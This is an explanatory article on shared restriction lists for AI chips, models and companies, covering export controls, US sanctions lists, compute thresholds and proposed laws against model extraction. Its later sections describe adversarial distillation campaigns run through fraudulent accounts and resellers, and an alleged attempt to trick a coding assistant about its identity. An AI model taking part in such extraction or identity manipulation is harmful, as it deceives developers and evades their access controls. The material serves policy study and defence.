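# Shared lists of restricted AI models, datasets and actors: design, errors and enforcement

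## What a shared restriction list is and which ones cover AI

A shared restriction list names people or things for more than one organisation or government to refuse, control or exclude. Banks and exporters have used such lists for decades. A bank checks new customers against its government's list of sanctioned people, and a maker of machine tools checks the buyer before shipping. In artificial intelligence (AI), governments use such lists mainly to keep advanced chips from particular companies, and US lawmakers have proposed one for foreign companies that copy an American model by training on its answers. Nearly all of these lists are national, and some exist only in draft.

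Governments tend to use a list when a broader ban would cost too much. Lowe makes this point in *The “China Threat” Lists Hadn’t Been Talking* about the United States and China, whose economies depend on each other too heavily for country-wide sanctions. The government tells companies in advance whom to avoid, and the companies check for those parties themselves. If a company deals with a listed party anyway, the government has a stronger case for penalizing it.

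A registry, by contrast, records things without restricting them, although some filing requirements do both. The Global Network Initiative's *4.3.1 “Hard” Governance in AI Deployment* gives the example of China, where developers may not deploy a model until they have filed a security self-assessment with the internet regulator. An incident database collects events. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US standards agency, describes incident reporting as a formal notice that usually goes from a company to an authority after something has gone wrong. This notice does not require anyone to turn a customer away.

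A general rule applies to everyone who fits a description, without an official having to name them first. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits certain uses of AI, whoever the user is. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) describes another general rule, from the US Commerce Department, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It imposes licence requirements to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced US computing power in data centres abroad. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reported on a one-off Commerce Department order of June 2026 that cut off foreign access to two models. The order named models, as a list might, but it bound only one developer and gave other developers nothing to check against.

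### What a list can name

Four sorts of thing can appear on a list: technologies or capabilities, companies or people, models, and datasets.

A control list defines technologies by their technical features, so that an exporter can measure a chip and know whether it needs a licence. An AI system's capabilities are harder to define. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of international dialogues on AI safety, proposes ruling out systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, that unduly increase their own power, or that substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction. These are statements of principle, and a compliance officer could not apply "unduly" to a particular model without a test and a threshold.

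Companies and people are the easiest entries to check because they have names and addresses, but a company can easily get round a listing by setting up a subsidiary under another name. The US ban on DeepSeek in defence systems relies on model names, but anyone can copy and rename an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are free to download. Datasets are the least developed category. The closest US example in Lowe's survey is the Justice Department's rule on bulk data, which restricts transfers of genomic, health, location and similar data above certain volumes, but its list names the parties who may not receive the data rather than specific datasets.

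### From nomination to review

Any restriction list goes through seven steps: nomination, evidence, decision, publication, screening, consequence and review. The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues put forward in August, specifies most of them. It targets adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs without the owner's permission. The bill's term for this is a model extraction attack. Congress has not passed the bill, but it is the most complete design so far for an AI-specific list.

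Under the bill, some nominations would come from industry. Owners of closed models could report attacks to the Commerce Department through a voluntary, confidential channel, and the department would have 180 days to complete a first assessment. Officials could infer an attacker's purpose from the volume and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of many accounts, and a match with another model's development timeline. A large legitimate customer could produce some of the same patterns.

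Existing lists can also set a low threshold for adding a party. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other firms on the Entity List, its list of parties subject to export restrictions, because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the department did not state that any diversion had occurred.

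The Commerce Department would decide who goes on the BLADE Act's list, in coordination with the other agencies on the government's export policy committee. Official agreement on a name does not always lead to a listing. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the Trump administration then held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

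The department would publish the list on an open website, but it could not disclose a developer's confidential information without that developer's permission. A listed company might therefore see its name but little of the case against it. Exporters, banks and anyone else with a legal duty to check would do the screening, which means comparing customers, models or data with the list to find matches.

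Within 210 days of the law's enactment, officials would have to add the identified entities, and any subsidiary in which they hold 50 percent or more, to the Entity List, and the president would have to block the entities' property in the United States. Brokers who knowingly supply accounts to get around a developer's location restrictions would face the same penalties, although the public list covers only those who conducted or directed attacks.

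Review is the least developed part of the design. The public list would show attackers from "the past year", which suggests that names would drop off over time, but the bill sets no such limit on the Entity List entry or the asset freeze. The president could waive either penalty by certifying to Congress that the waiver is in the national interest. The bill has no procedure of its own for a listed company to contest the finding.

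### How lists differ

A denylist permits everything except what it names, so an unknown newcomer gets through. An allowlist permits only what it names, so the newcomer has to wait until it is added. Most lists of parties are denylists. Anthropic used an allowlist when it first offered its Mythos model only to a set group of organisations that could use it to patch security holes (Masnick, 2026, *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*).

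A blocklist can also become an allowlist in practice. The US Federal Communications Commission began its Covered List with named suppliers of telecoms equipment. It has since added whole categories of foreign-made equipment, including drones, routers and advanced robots. New products in those categories can reach the US market only if the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security approves them.

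Some lists impose legal restrictions, while others only warn. The Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States began closer to a warning. Lowe recounts that readers first treated it as a guide to strategy, but since June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with the listed companies. The list still does not restrict most private business. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), relaying a Financial Times investigation, reported that both developers had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. These sales were lawful, although the parent companies are on the 1260H list.

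Whether to publish the list is a separate choice. A public list gives fair notice to everyone, including the listed parties, who can then object or try to evade the restrictions. Keeping the list confidential protects sources and detection methods, but a listed party may never learn why suppliers have stopped replying.

The most important legal difference is between export controls and sanctions. Export controls govern the movement of specified goods, software and technology. If a company is on the Entity List, exporters need a licence to send it items covered by US export rules, but the listing does not stop American firms from buying its products. Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese chipmaker, has been on the list since 2022, but Lowe reports that Apple is looking to use its memory chips. Sanctions govern all dealings with a party, regardless of what is traded, and usually freeze its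 assets and forbid transactions with it. The BLADE Act would impose both, so a chip supplier would need a licence and a bank would have to freeze the target's account, with exceptions for food, medicine and humanitarian aid.

### The lists that touch AI today

The table covers the main lists in force, together with one voluntary exchange and one proposal.

| List | Owner | What it covers | Consequence | Status |
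|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Control List | US Commerce Department | Technologies, including advanced AI chips | Exporters need a licence for many destinations | In force |
| Entity List | US Commerce Department | Foreign companies and other parties | Exporters need a licence, usually with a presumption of refusal | In force; seven additions in November 2026 |
| SDN list | US Treasury | Sanctioned people and companies | Frozen assets; no transactions | In force |
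| NS-CMIC list | US Treasury | Companies in China's military-industrial complex | US persons may not trade their public securities | In force |
| 1260H list | Pentagon | Chinese military companies operating in the US | No Pentagon contracts; from June 2027, no purchases containing their components | In force |
| Chinese export control list | China's Ministry of Commerce | Foreign companies and organisations | No dual-use items of Chinese origin | In force; ten US additions in June 2026 |
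| Limits on DeepSeek on government devices | Individual governments | One developer's AI tools | Officials may not use them, or only within limits | In force in some countries |
| Frontier Model Forum exchange | Member AI companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | No stated duty to refuse anyone | Voluntary, since March 2025 |
| AI Model Extraction Attackers List | US Commerce Department | Foreign parties that conduct or direct extraction attacks | Entity List entry and asset freeze | Proposed in the U.S. Senate |

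Developers and governments across countries do not share a single list of restricted AI models, datasets or actors. Governments coordinate control lists of technologies, mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among about forty states. Each state applies the list through its own law, and AI developers are not parties to the agreement. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI developers, exchange information that may include potential threat actors. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* sets out the forum's plans to bring in other companies and set up channels to governments.

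The 2026 proposals would not close the gap, because each would create a list belonging to one government. Besides the BLADE Act, a House bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would also create a public list of those responsible for extraction attacks, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the House bill cleared committee in April by 43 votes to 0. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that it would cost $35 million through 2031, if Congress appropriates the money.

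Other efforts concentrate on advice and warnings, and none appears to bring a common list closer. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October bill that would produce guidance and convene industry. *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a group that brings developers and essential services together to share information about software vulnerabilities. *Beijing wants to curb overseas access to China's leading AI models* (The News International, 2026) reported in July that Beijing had discussed barring foreigners from China's most advanced models.

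Sharing has gone furthest inside the US government. Since March 2026 the Pentagon has required recipients of its research money to certify that they will not use it to collaborate with anyone on any of ten lists, most of which other agencies run. A December 2025 law gives the Treasury until 18 December 2026 to set up a process for four departments to exchange data and jointly consider investment restrictions on companies already on the Entity List, the 1260H list or a related military list.

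### For and against sharing

Sharing restriction lists is useful because an actor refused by one developer can turn to another. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The Commerce Department published its own entry for the company seventeen months later. Until then, another supplier could have screened Megaspeed against the Entity List and found no match. Sharing evidence can also help developers detect a distillation campaign that spreads its queries across several of them and may look unremarkable to each. There is some evidence that refusals work when the leading developers all strengthen their safeguards. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the next flagship model of Z.AI, a Chinese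 developer. This is a single anonymous account and concerns each company's own defences, but it suggests that denying access to the strongest models is useful.

The case against shared lists is that they also spread errors, exclusion and political misuse. One of the ten lists in the Pentagon's research rule concerns forced labour in Xinjiang, so a company that officials named for its labour practices also loses research partners in unrelated fields. Lowe warns that an agency that adopts other agencies' lists may disagree with their additions, or face a different risk from the one that led to the entry. Definitions can also be too broad. The BLADE Act counts a breach of a developer's terms of service as a possible extraction attack and applies to foreign persons in any country, so a university laboratory in Lyon that trained a small model on a chatbot's answers could qualify. The Center for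 Data Innovation (2026), which supports action against large-scale theft, wants changes to the House bill so that it does not discourage legitimate research. When China barred dual-use exports to ten US entities in June 2026, a ministry spokesperson called it a response to new Chinese names on the Pentagon's list, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). A developer that adopted both governments' lists in full would therefore include entries that stem from their dispute. The danger is greatest where a match triggers automatic refusal, and much smaller where it only prompts someone to look at the evidence again.

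## Lists of controlled technologies and capabilities

During the Cold War, Western allies used COCOM, a 17-member body, to keep a joint control list aimed at the Soviet bloc. They dissolved COCOM in March 1994. Thirty-three countries, including Russia, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 to cover conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Australia Group has covered chemical and biological weapons since 1985. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes it as an informal group whose lists serve as de facto international standards.

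### From proposal to national law

A member government proposes a Wassenaar entry. Technical specialists from the member states review it in an Experts Group, and the plenary, which usually meets in December, adopts it only if no member objects.

Under the specialists' criteria, a listed dual-use item should be a major or key element in developing, producing or using military capabilities. The Wassenaar Arrangement's compilation of best practices (2018) adds practical criteria: whether countries outside the arrangement already supply the item, whether governments can control its export effectively, whether another regime covers it, and whether anyone can write "a clear and objective specification" of it. A machine tool with a stated accuracy easily meets the last criterion, but an AI model that "helps with weapons design" does not. A model that anyone can download is also readily available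 outside the arrangement and hard to control.

The Australia Group uses looser factors, and its members may add to them. Members consider whether anyone has sought or used an item for chemical or biological weapons, whether it has significant potential for such use, whether a control would hinder proliferation, and whether governments could enforce that control at a reasonable cost. Because potential counts, the group can list an item before anyone has misused it. Whoever lists AI capabilities would need to be able to do the same, because the worst uses the list would guard against have not happened yet.

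Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, argued that cooperation on export controls assumes governments know whom to target, can control transfers across borders, and can define the controlled items. The last two assumptions are hardest to meet for AI, because a trained model is a file and its capabilities have no agreed unit of measurement.

An adopted entry binds exporters only through each member's own law, and national officials decide whether to grant each licence. Some members have also interpreted the lists differently from the start. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) include a footnote in which Russia and Ukraine describe the munitions list as a "reference list" for choosing dual-use goods to control.

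The Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement also use catch-all controls, because a list will always have gaps. Under the Australia Group's version, a government can require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item may be intended for a chemical or biological weapons programme. Wassenaar's version is narrower and covers military uses in places under an arms embargo.

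### Refusals and undercutting

Wassenaar members tell each other about refusals to make it harder for a refused buyer to place the same order elsewhere. For most dual-use items, they report totals twice a year. For items on the shorter Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists, they report each refusal separately, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. These notices typically give the item, the quantity, the names and addresses of the buyer and any intermediaries, the stated use and the reason for refusing. Members keep the notices confidential, so the control list of technologies in effect also produces an unpublished list of the parties involved.

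Another Wassenaar member can still approve a refused sale. If it approves an essentially identical transaction within three years of the refusal, and the item is on one of the two shorter lists, it has to notify the others within the same 30 to 60 days, by which time the goods may have left. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Wassenaar lacks the no-undercut rule that COCOM had.

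The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) allow a member to grant an export application essentially identical to one that another member has refused only after consulting that member. The second government must hear the reasons for the refusal but can still approve the export. The rule lapses when the original refusal expires or the refusing government withdraws it, and it does not cover refusals under catch-all controls.

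The definition of "essentially identical" is also narrow. It means the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications, going to the same consignee. If a buyer reorders through a new trading company, the order falls outside the definition, at least as written.

Timing would matter even more for access to AI models. A customer that one developer has refused could get the answers it wants from another well within 60 days, so a notice sent afterwards would come too late. A duty to consult first would be more useful, although it would slow sales to legitimate customers.

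### When one member blocks an entry

The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so every member has a veto. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto kept several additions off the Wassenaar lists. Removing Russia is unrealistic because Russia would have to agree, according to an analysis relayed by WorldECR (2024), a trade publication on export controls. The analysis also blames slow updates on the single plenary each year.

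Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still revise some entries on its lists. According to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), they updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, parachutes and ceramic composites, among others, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. These changes are useful, but the examples do not include advanced computing chips.

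Members have worked around the veto by adopting the blocked entries themselves. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department introduced a framework for controls among like-minded countries, which CFISS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* treats as an early step towards a new regime without Russia. The European Commission also updated the EU's dual-use list in September 2026, adding chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, according to the Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update combined the 2025 decisions of Wassenaar, the Australia Group and a nuclear suppliers' group with further commitments that EU members had accepted within Wassenaar.

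This keeps the technical work shared without requiring everyone to agree, but the process is still slow. Even the uncontroversial changes from the December 2025 plenary took nine months to reach the EU's list. Entries adopted by separate governments can also diverge until they conflict.

### The US entry for model weights

The United States has made the only attempt to put model weights, a model's trained parameters, on a control list. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips, for which it set up a worldwide licensing system, but it also created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models.

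*Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) explains that exporters would have needed a licence to send abroad, or transfer within a foreign country, the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a companion foreign direct product rule for the same weights. Such rules extend US controls to certain items that companies make abroad with American technology.

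Open-weight models were exempt regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. The exemption had a practical justification, since a licence requirement cannot restrict access to a file that is already public. But it meant that a developer needed a licence to send its weights to a single foreign laboratory, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

The entry would also have controlled only the movement of the weights. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes the bureau's long-held position that no export takes place when a foreigner uses software on an American server without being able to download it. On that reading, customers abroad could have queried a controlled model as often as they liked without a licence. The entry might have made it harder to move a model to another country, but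 it would have done nothing about adversarial distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

Most requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule were due to apply in mid-May 2025, 120 days after publication. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Bureau of Industry and Security under the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, and lawyers could not be sure which parts still applied.

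The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), noting that the rule had "never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) lists 4E091, the entry for model weights, among the provisions removed, while some chip provisions survive. The US control list therefore no longer has such an entry, and there is no enforcement record from which to judge whether one could work.

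The new rule also sets a threshold for access to data centres. Exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know that the data centre will provide companies based in China or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The unit combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 chip scores roughly 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. If those chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The limit on hardware is thus far stricter than the old limit on weights. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, to spare harmless uses.

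### Other ways to write an entry

An entry for an AI capability should define it in terms that companies and officials can measure. The entry should also stay current as the technology changes and exclude harmless systems.

The training compute threshold in 4E091, 10^26 operations, was relatively easy to measure. A language model's training compute is commonly approximated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens comes out at almost exactly 10^26. The developer knows both figures but outsiders often know neither, so a government would still depend on the developer's records. Training compute is also a poor guide to harm, because a large model trained only to forecast the weather could exceed the threshold while a small one trained on dangerous biology stayed below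 it.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act restricts practices rather than particular models. As adopted in 2024, it prohibits eight, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, and inferring people's emotions at work or in school. An inspector can establish whether an employer is running emotion recognition on its staff without knowing how the model was trained. The ban on manipulation is harder to apply because it depends on whether a technique materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

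A list of prohibited practices goes out of date slowly, because a ban on social scoring still applies when someone uses a better model to do it. It can also separate harmful from harmless uses of the same system. The ban on inferring emotions, for example, has an exception for medical and safety reasons. But such a list offers little protection against a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, because it only prohibits certain uses. The Commission must review the list every year, and adding a practice takes new legislation.

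The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission and lets it argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. This process is slower than applying a threshold alone, but it lets officials exempt models that the threshold wrongly includes and add ones that it misses.

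Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission had not published the list when the duties on developers took effect in August 2025. The list would be closer to a registry than to a restriction list, although developers of designated models have to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

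The most ambitious approach is to list dangerous traits. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, but it has not become law. Listing traits is attractive because they describe what a system can do, so a developer could not escape the ban by training more efficiently.

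Measurement is the weak point, as it is for the IDAIS red lines. Even if two laboratories agree on a test and a pass mark, the result may depend on the tools and time they give the model. A test can also go out of date even if the wording of the law does not. The traits may also cover harmless systems. Reason magazine argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Some of that breadth may be deliberate, since the bill would also pause advanced AI development, but it would still make the traits a poor basis for a shared list, whose entries have to distinguish the few systems to refuse from the many to leave alone.

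### How a compute threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (plausible range roughly 5 to 14 months). If the halving time is h months, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 × 2^(−t/h) after t months.

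The table applies this to 4E091, showing how much of the original 10^26 operations a developer would need to match a model that was exactly at the threshold in January 2025.

| Halving time | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 19% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| 8 months | 35% | 12.5% | 4.4% |
| 14 months | 55% | 30% | 17% |

On the middle estimate, the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls tenfold in about 27 months. A model as capable as one that only just needed a licence in January 2025 could therefore be trained with 10^25 operations by spring 2027, and its developer could export the weights without a licence. The estimate comes from models released up to 2023, so the current rate may differ. Even the slowest rate in the table would leave the threshold badly out of date within three years.

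Distillation makes the problem worse because it lets a developer skip much of the original work. Letting a model reason for longer when it answers also makes it worse, because a count of training operations doesn't include that computing.

As chips improve and budgets grow, more developers can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and many of their models will be ordinary by then. A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover a harmless model that was trained inefficiently while exempting a dangerous one that needed less compute.

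Officials can change the threshold, but they first have to decide its purpose. A threshold meant to control a particular dangerous capability has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and will cover more and more developers, while one meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the Act's threshold without a new law, for reasons that include algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Each adjustment to a common list under the Wassenaar rules would need every member's consent at a plenary that normally meets once a year. On the middle estimate, the computing needed for a given capability falls by almost two-thirds in that time.

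## Lists of companies and people

Naming a company avoids the measurement problem that weakens control lists. To keep chips from a particular AI developer, officials have to identify the developer and show that it meets the legal test for a listing, without having to define a dangerous model. The legal test, the penalty and the number of people who must comply vary a great deal from one US list to another.

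### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, the departments of Defense, State and Energy have seats, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), the legal standard for listing a party is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

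This standard is far lower than a criminal court's, and the committee can act on a risk before anything has happened. It does need specific facts about the party, so a general suspicion of an industry or a country should not be enough. But "contrary to national security or foreign policy" is a broad category. On one day in March 2025, the bureau added 80 parties for reasons ranging from hypersonic weapons to the training of Chinese military pilots. Twelve were listed for developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for Chinese customers with close ties to the military industry. Two more had sold products to companies already on the list.

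The committee adds a party by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. With four departments voting, three votes are enough to add a company, and any one department can block its removal. Changes to an entry also require a unanimous vote, including those that tighten it by adding a new alias or address.

The Commerce Department then publishes the entry as a final rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The law lets it do so without prior notice or public comment, so a company may first learn of its listing from the rule itself. The department opened an investigation into Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of links to chip diversion, in 2024 and filed the rule listing it on 23 November 2026. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, reported the next day that investigations in Singapore and the United States were still under way. The Justice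 Department leads the American criminal case, and Bot Mutiny found no report of charges.

The licence requirement for Megaspeed covers even ordinary goods that another buyer in Singapore could buy without one. The rule names seven companies separately, several of them Megaspeed affiliates. The bureau has suspended its ownership rule until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026), so naming affiliates matters more than usual.

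### What a listing leaves open

The bureau put Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now known as Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernization through AI. The listing restricts what goes to the company, but Lowe notes that it does not cover purely financial dealings. Americans can still download Z.AI's open-weight models and pay for access to the others, unless a separate rule applies, such as a ban on using them on government devices.

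Buying from a listed company is harder to separate from exporting to it when the purchase turns into a collaboration. Lowe doubts that Apple could build a listed company's memory chips into its products without also sharing know-how, which could count as an export. An American firm could have the same problem if it sent Z.AI unpublished technical data to get a model adapted to its needs, but not if it only downloaded a published model, because it would send nothing back.

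A listing also does little to stop the developer from using American models. The bureau does not treat remote use of software as an export, so a listed company could query an American chatbot without a licence. The main obstacle would be the chatbot owner's terms and checks.

An Entity List entry alone also doesn't block some of the ways developers get computing power. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes Chinese developers renting American cloud services through intermediaries, using data centres in Southeast Asia, and physically carrying training data abroad for processing. The Commerce Department's new rule on remote access to chips covers some of these methods, but it sets a general threshold rather than naming anyone.

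### Treasury sanctions and the Pentagon's list

The Treasury's SDN list is much harsher. Officials add parties to it under sanctions programmes. Presidents usually create these programmes by executive order under an emergency-powers law, and each order describes the conduct that can lead to a designation. The Pentagon's 1260H list is based on a company's status rather than its conduct. Congress told the Pentagon to identify Chinese military companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. A company can qualify as military by contributing to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use.

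| List | Standard of proof | Consequence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts; a significant future risk is enough | Exporters need a licence, usually with a presumption of refusal | Anyone, in any country, who ships items covered by US export rules |
| SDN list | The Treasury determines that a party meets a programme's criteria; the emergency-powers law sets no standard of proof | Frozen assets and no transactions | All dealings by US persons, including with companies at least half owned by listed parties |
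| 1260H list | The Pentagon determines that a company meets the legal definition; the law sets no separate standard of proof | No Pentagon contracts; from June 2027, no purchases containing the company's components | Pentagon suppliers, and others where a law or agency borrows the list |

The lack of standards of proof matters less in practice because judges apply one when a listed company sues, but it still matters to anyone else who relies on these lists. A developer that copies names from all three lists treats a predicted risk, a finding about conduct and a finding about corporate character as equivalent.

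An SDN designation would come closest to stopping Americans from using a developer's models, because they could not pay the developer for access or sign a contract with it. The designation might not block free downloads, since the emergency-powers law exempts "informational materials" and a court might decide that published model weights qualify.

The 1260H list has grown most quickly among well-known technology companies. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, the carmakers BYD and Nio, the robot maker Unitree and the networking company TP-Link, among others, and removed ten entities that were on the January 2025 version. In *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*, Frontado (2026) describes the additions as a move beyond the defence, surveillance and state-owned groups that the list had mostly covered. (Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published her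 article.) A law on biotechnology suppliers now uses the 1260H list as the default list of companies that federal agencies must avoid, and Lowe describes bills that would use it to refuse visas to former employees or stop the companies from holding US patents.

### DeepSeek and the pause in listings

The committee's approval has no legal effect until the Commerce Department publishes the entry, so its 2025 decision on DeepSeek, CXMT and more than a hundred other firms had not taken effect by June 2026. According to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, several anonymous sources said Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. The bureau did not directly answer questions about the delay, but said it used the Entity List and other tools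 daily.

The case against DeepSeek was already partly public. In 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get advanced American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. At least 75 of the companies whose listings had yet to be published worked in chip production, chipmaking equipment or AI modelling. Officials had also identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but did not list them either.

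One of Reuters' sources thought the obscure companies were the more important ones, because American suppliers may not know what those companies do. This seems right, since a parts distributor has no reason to suspect a trading company it has never heard of, whereas chip exporters already know who DeepSeek is without checking the Entity List.

Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, measured the pause for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. From 2018 to 2024, the bureau added to the Entity List every 35 days on average. It made no additions between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, the longest gap since 2008. At the earlier pace, it would have made about seven rounds of additions. The gap began around when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a trade truce at Busan in October 2025, after which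 the department paused export control actions affecting China.

The bureau resumed adding companies to the list with the Megaspeed rule of November 2026. If it added nobody over the summer and early autumn, the gap between additions was about thirteen months. The rule added seven companies, all listed under Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. It did not clear the backlog, and DeepSeek is not among the seven. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, so the department acted against part of a large Chinese group without adding a company in China.

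Koren and Spicher argue that a list loses value when officials stop updating it, because smuggling networks keep moving to new intermediaries. They give the example of Tenco Technology, which the bureau listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. The bureau had to amend the entry in 2022 and 2024 as the company changed its name. Enforcement also depends on the list. Six of the seven US export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 were for Entity List violations.

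In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill for "expedited consideration" of proposals to add or remove companies, according to its *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The bill might help with slow reviews, but in DeepSeek's case the delay came after the review was over.

### Six developers named in an advisory

Other agencies publicly named DeepSeek while its Entity List entry was pending. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of adversarial distillation. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), estimates that the six companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with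 the Chinese government's knowledge. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

The advisory recommends that American developers look for suspicious accounts and usage, subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, and compare findings with other developers and cloud providers. It places no restrictions on anyone. A developer could use the six names as a denylist, but would catch little that way, because the agencies say the companies buy access through resellers known as "transfer stations", and an account opened by a reseller will not carry a name such as Moonshot.

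The agencies allege that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax.

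The advisory contains other mistakes. It places DeepSeek's use of a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI released that model for anyone to download under a permissive licence. The developers' own disclosures still support the main accusation, but these mistakes would matter in a formal designation, which has to rest on specific facts.

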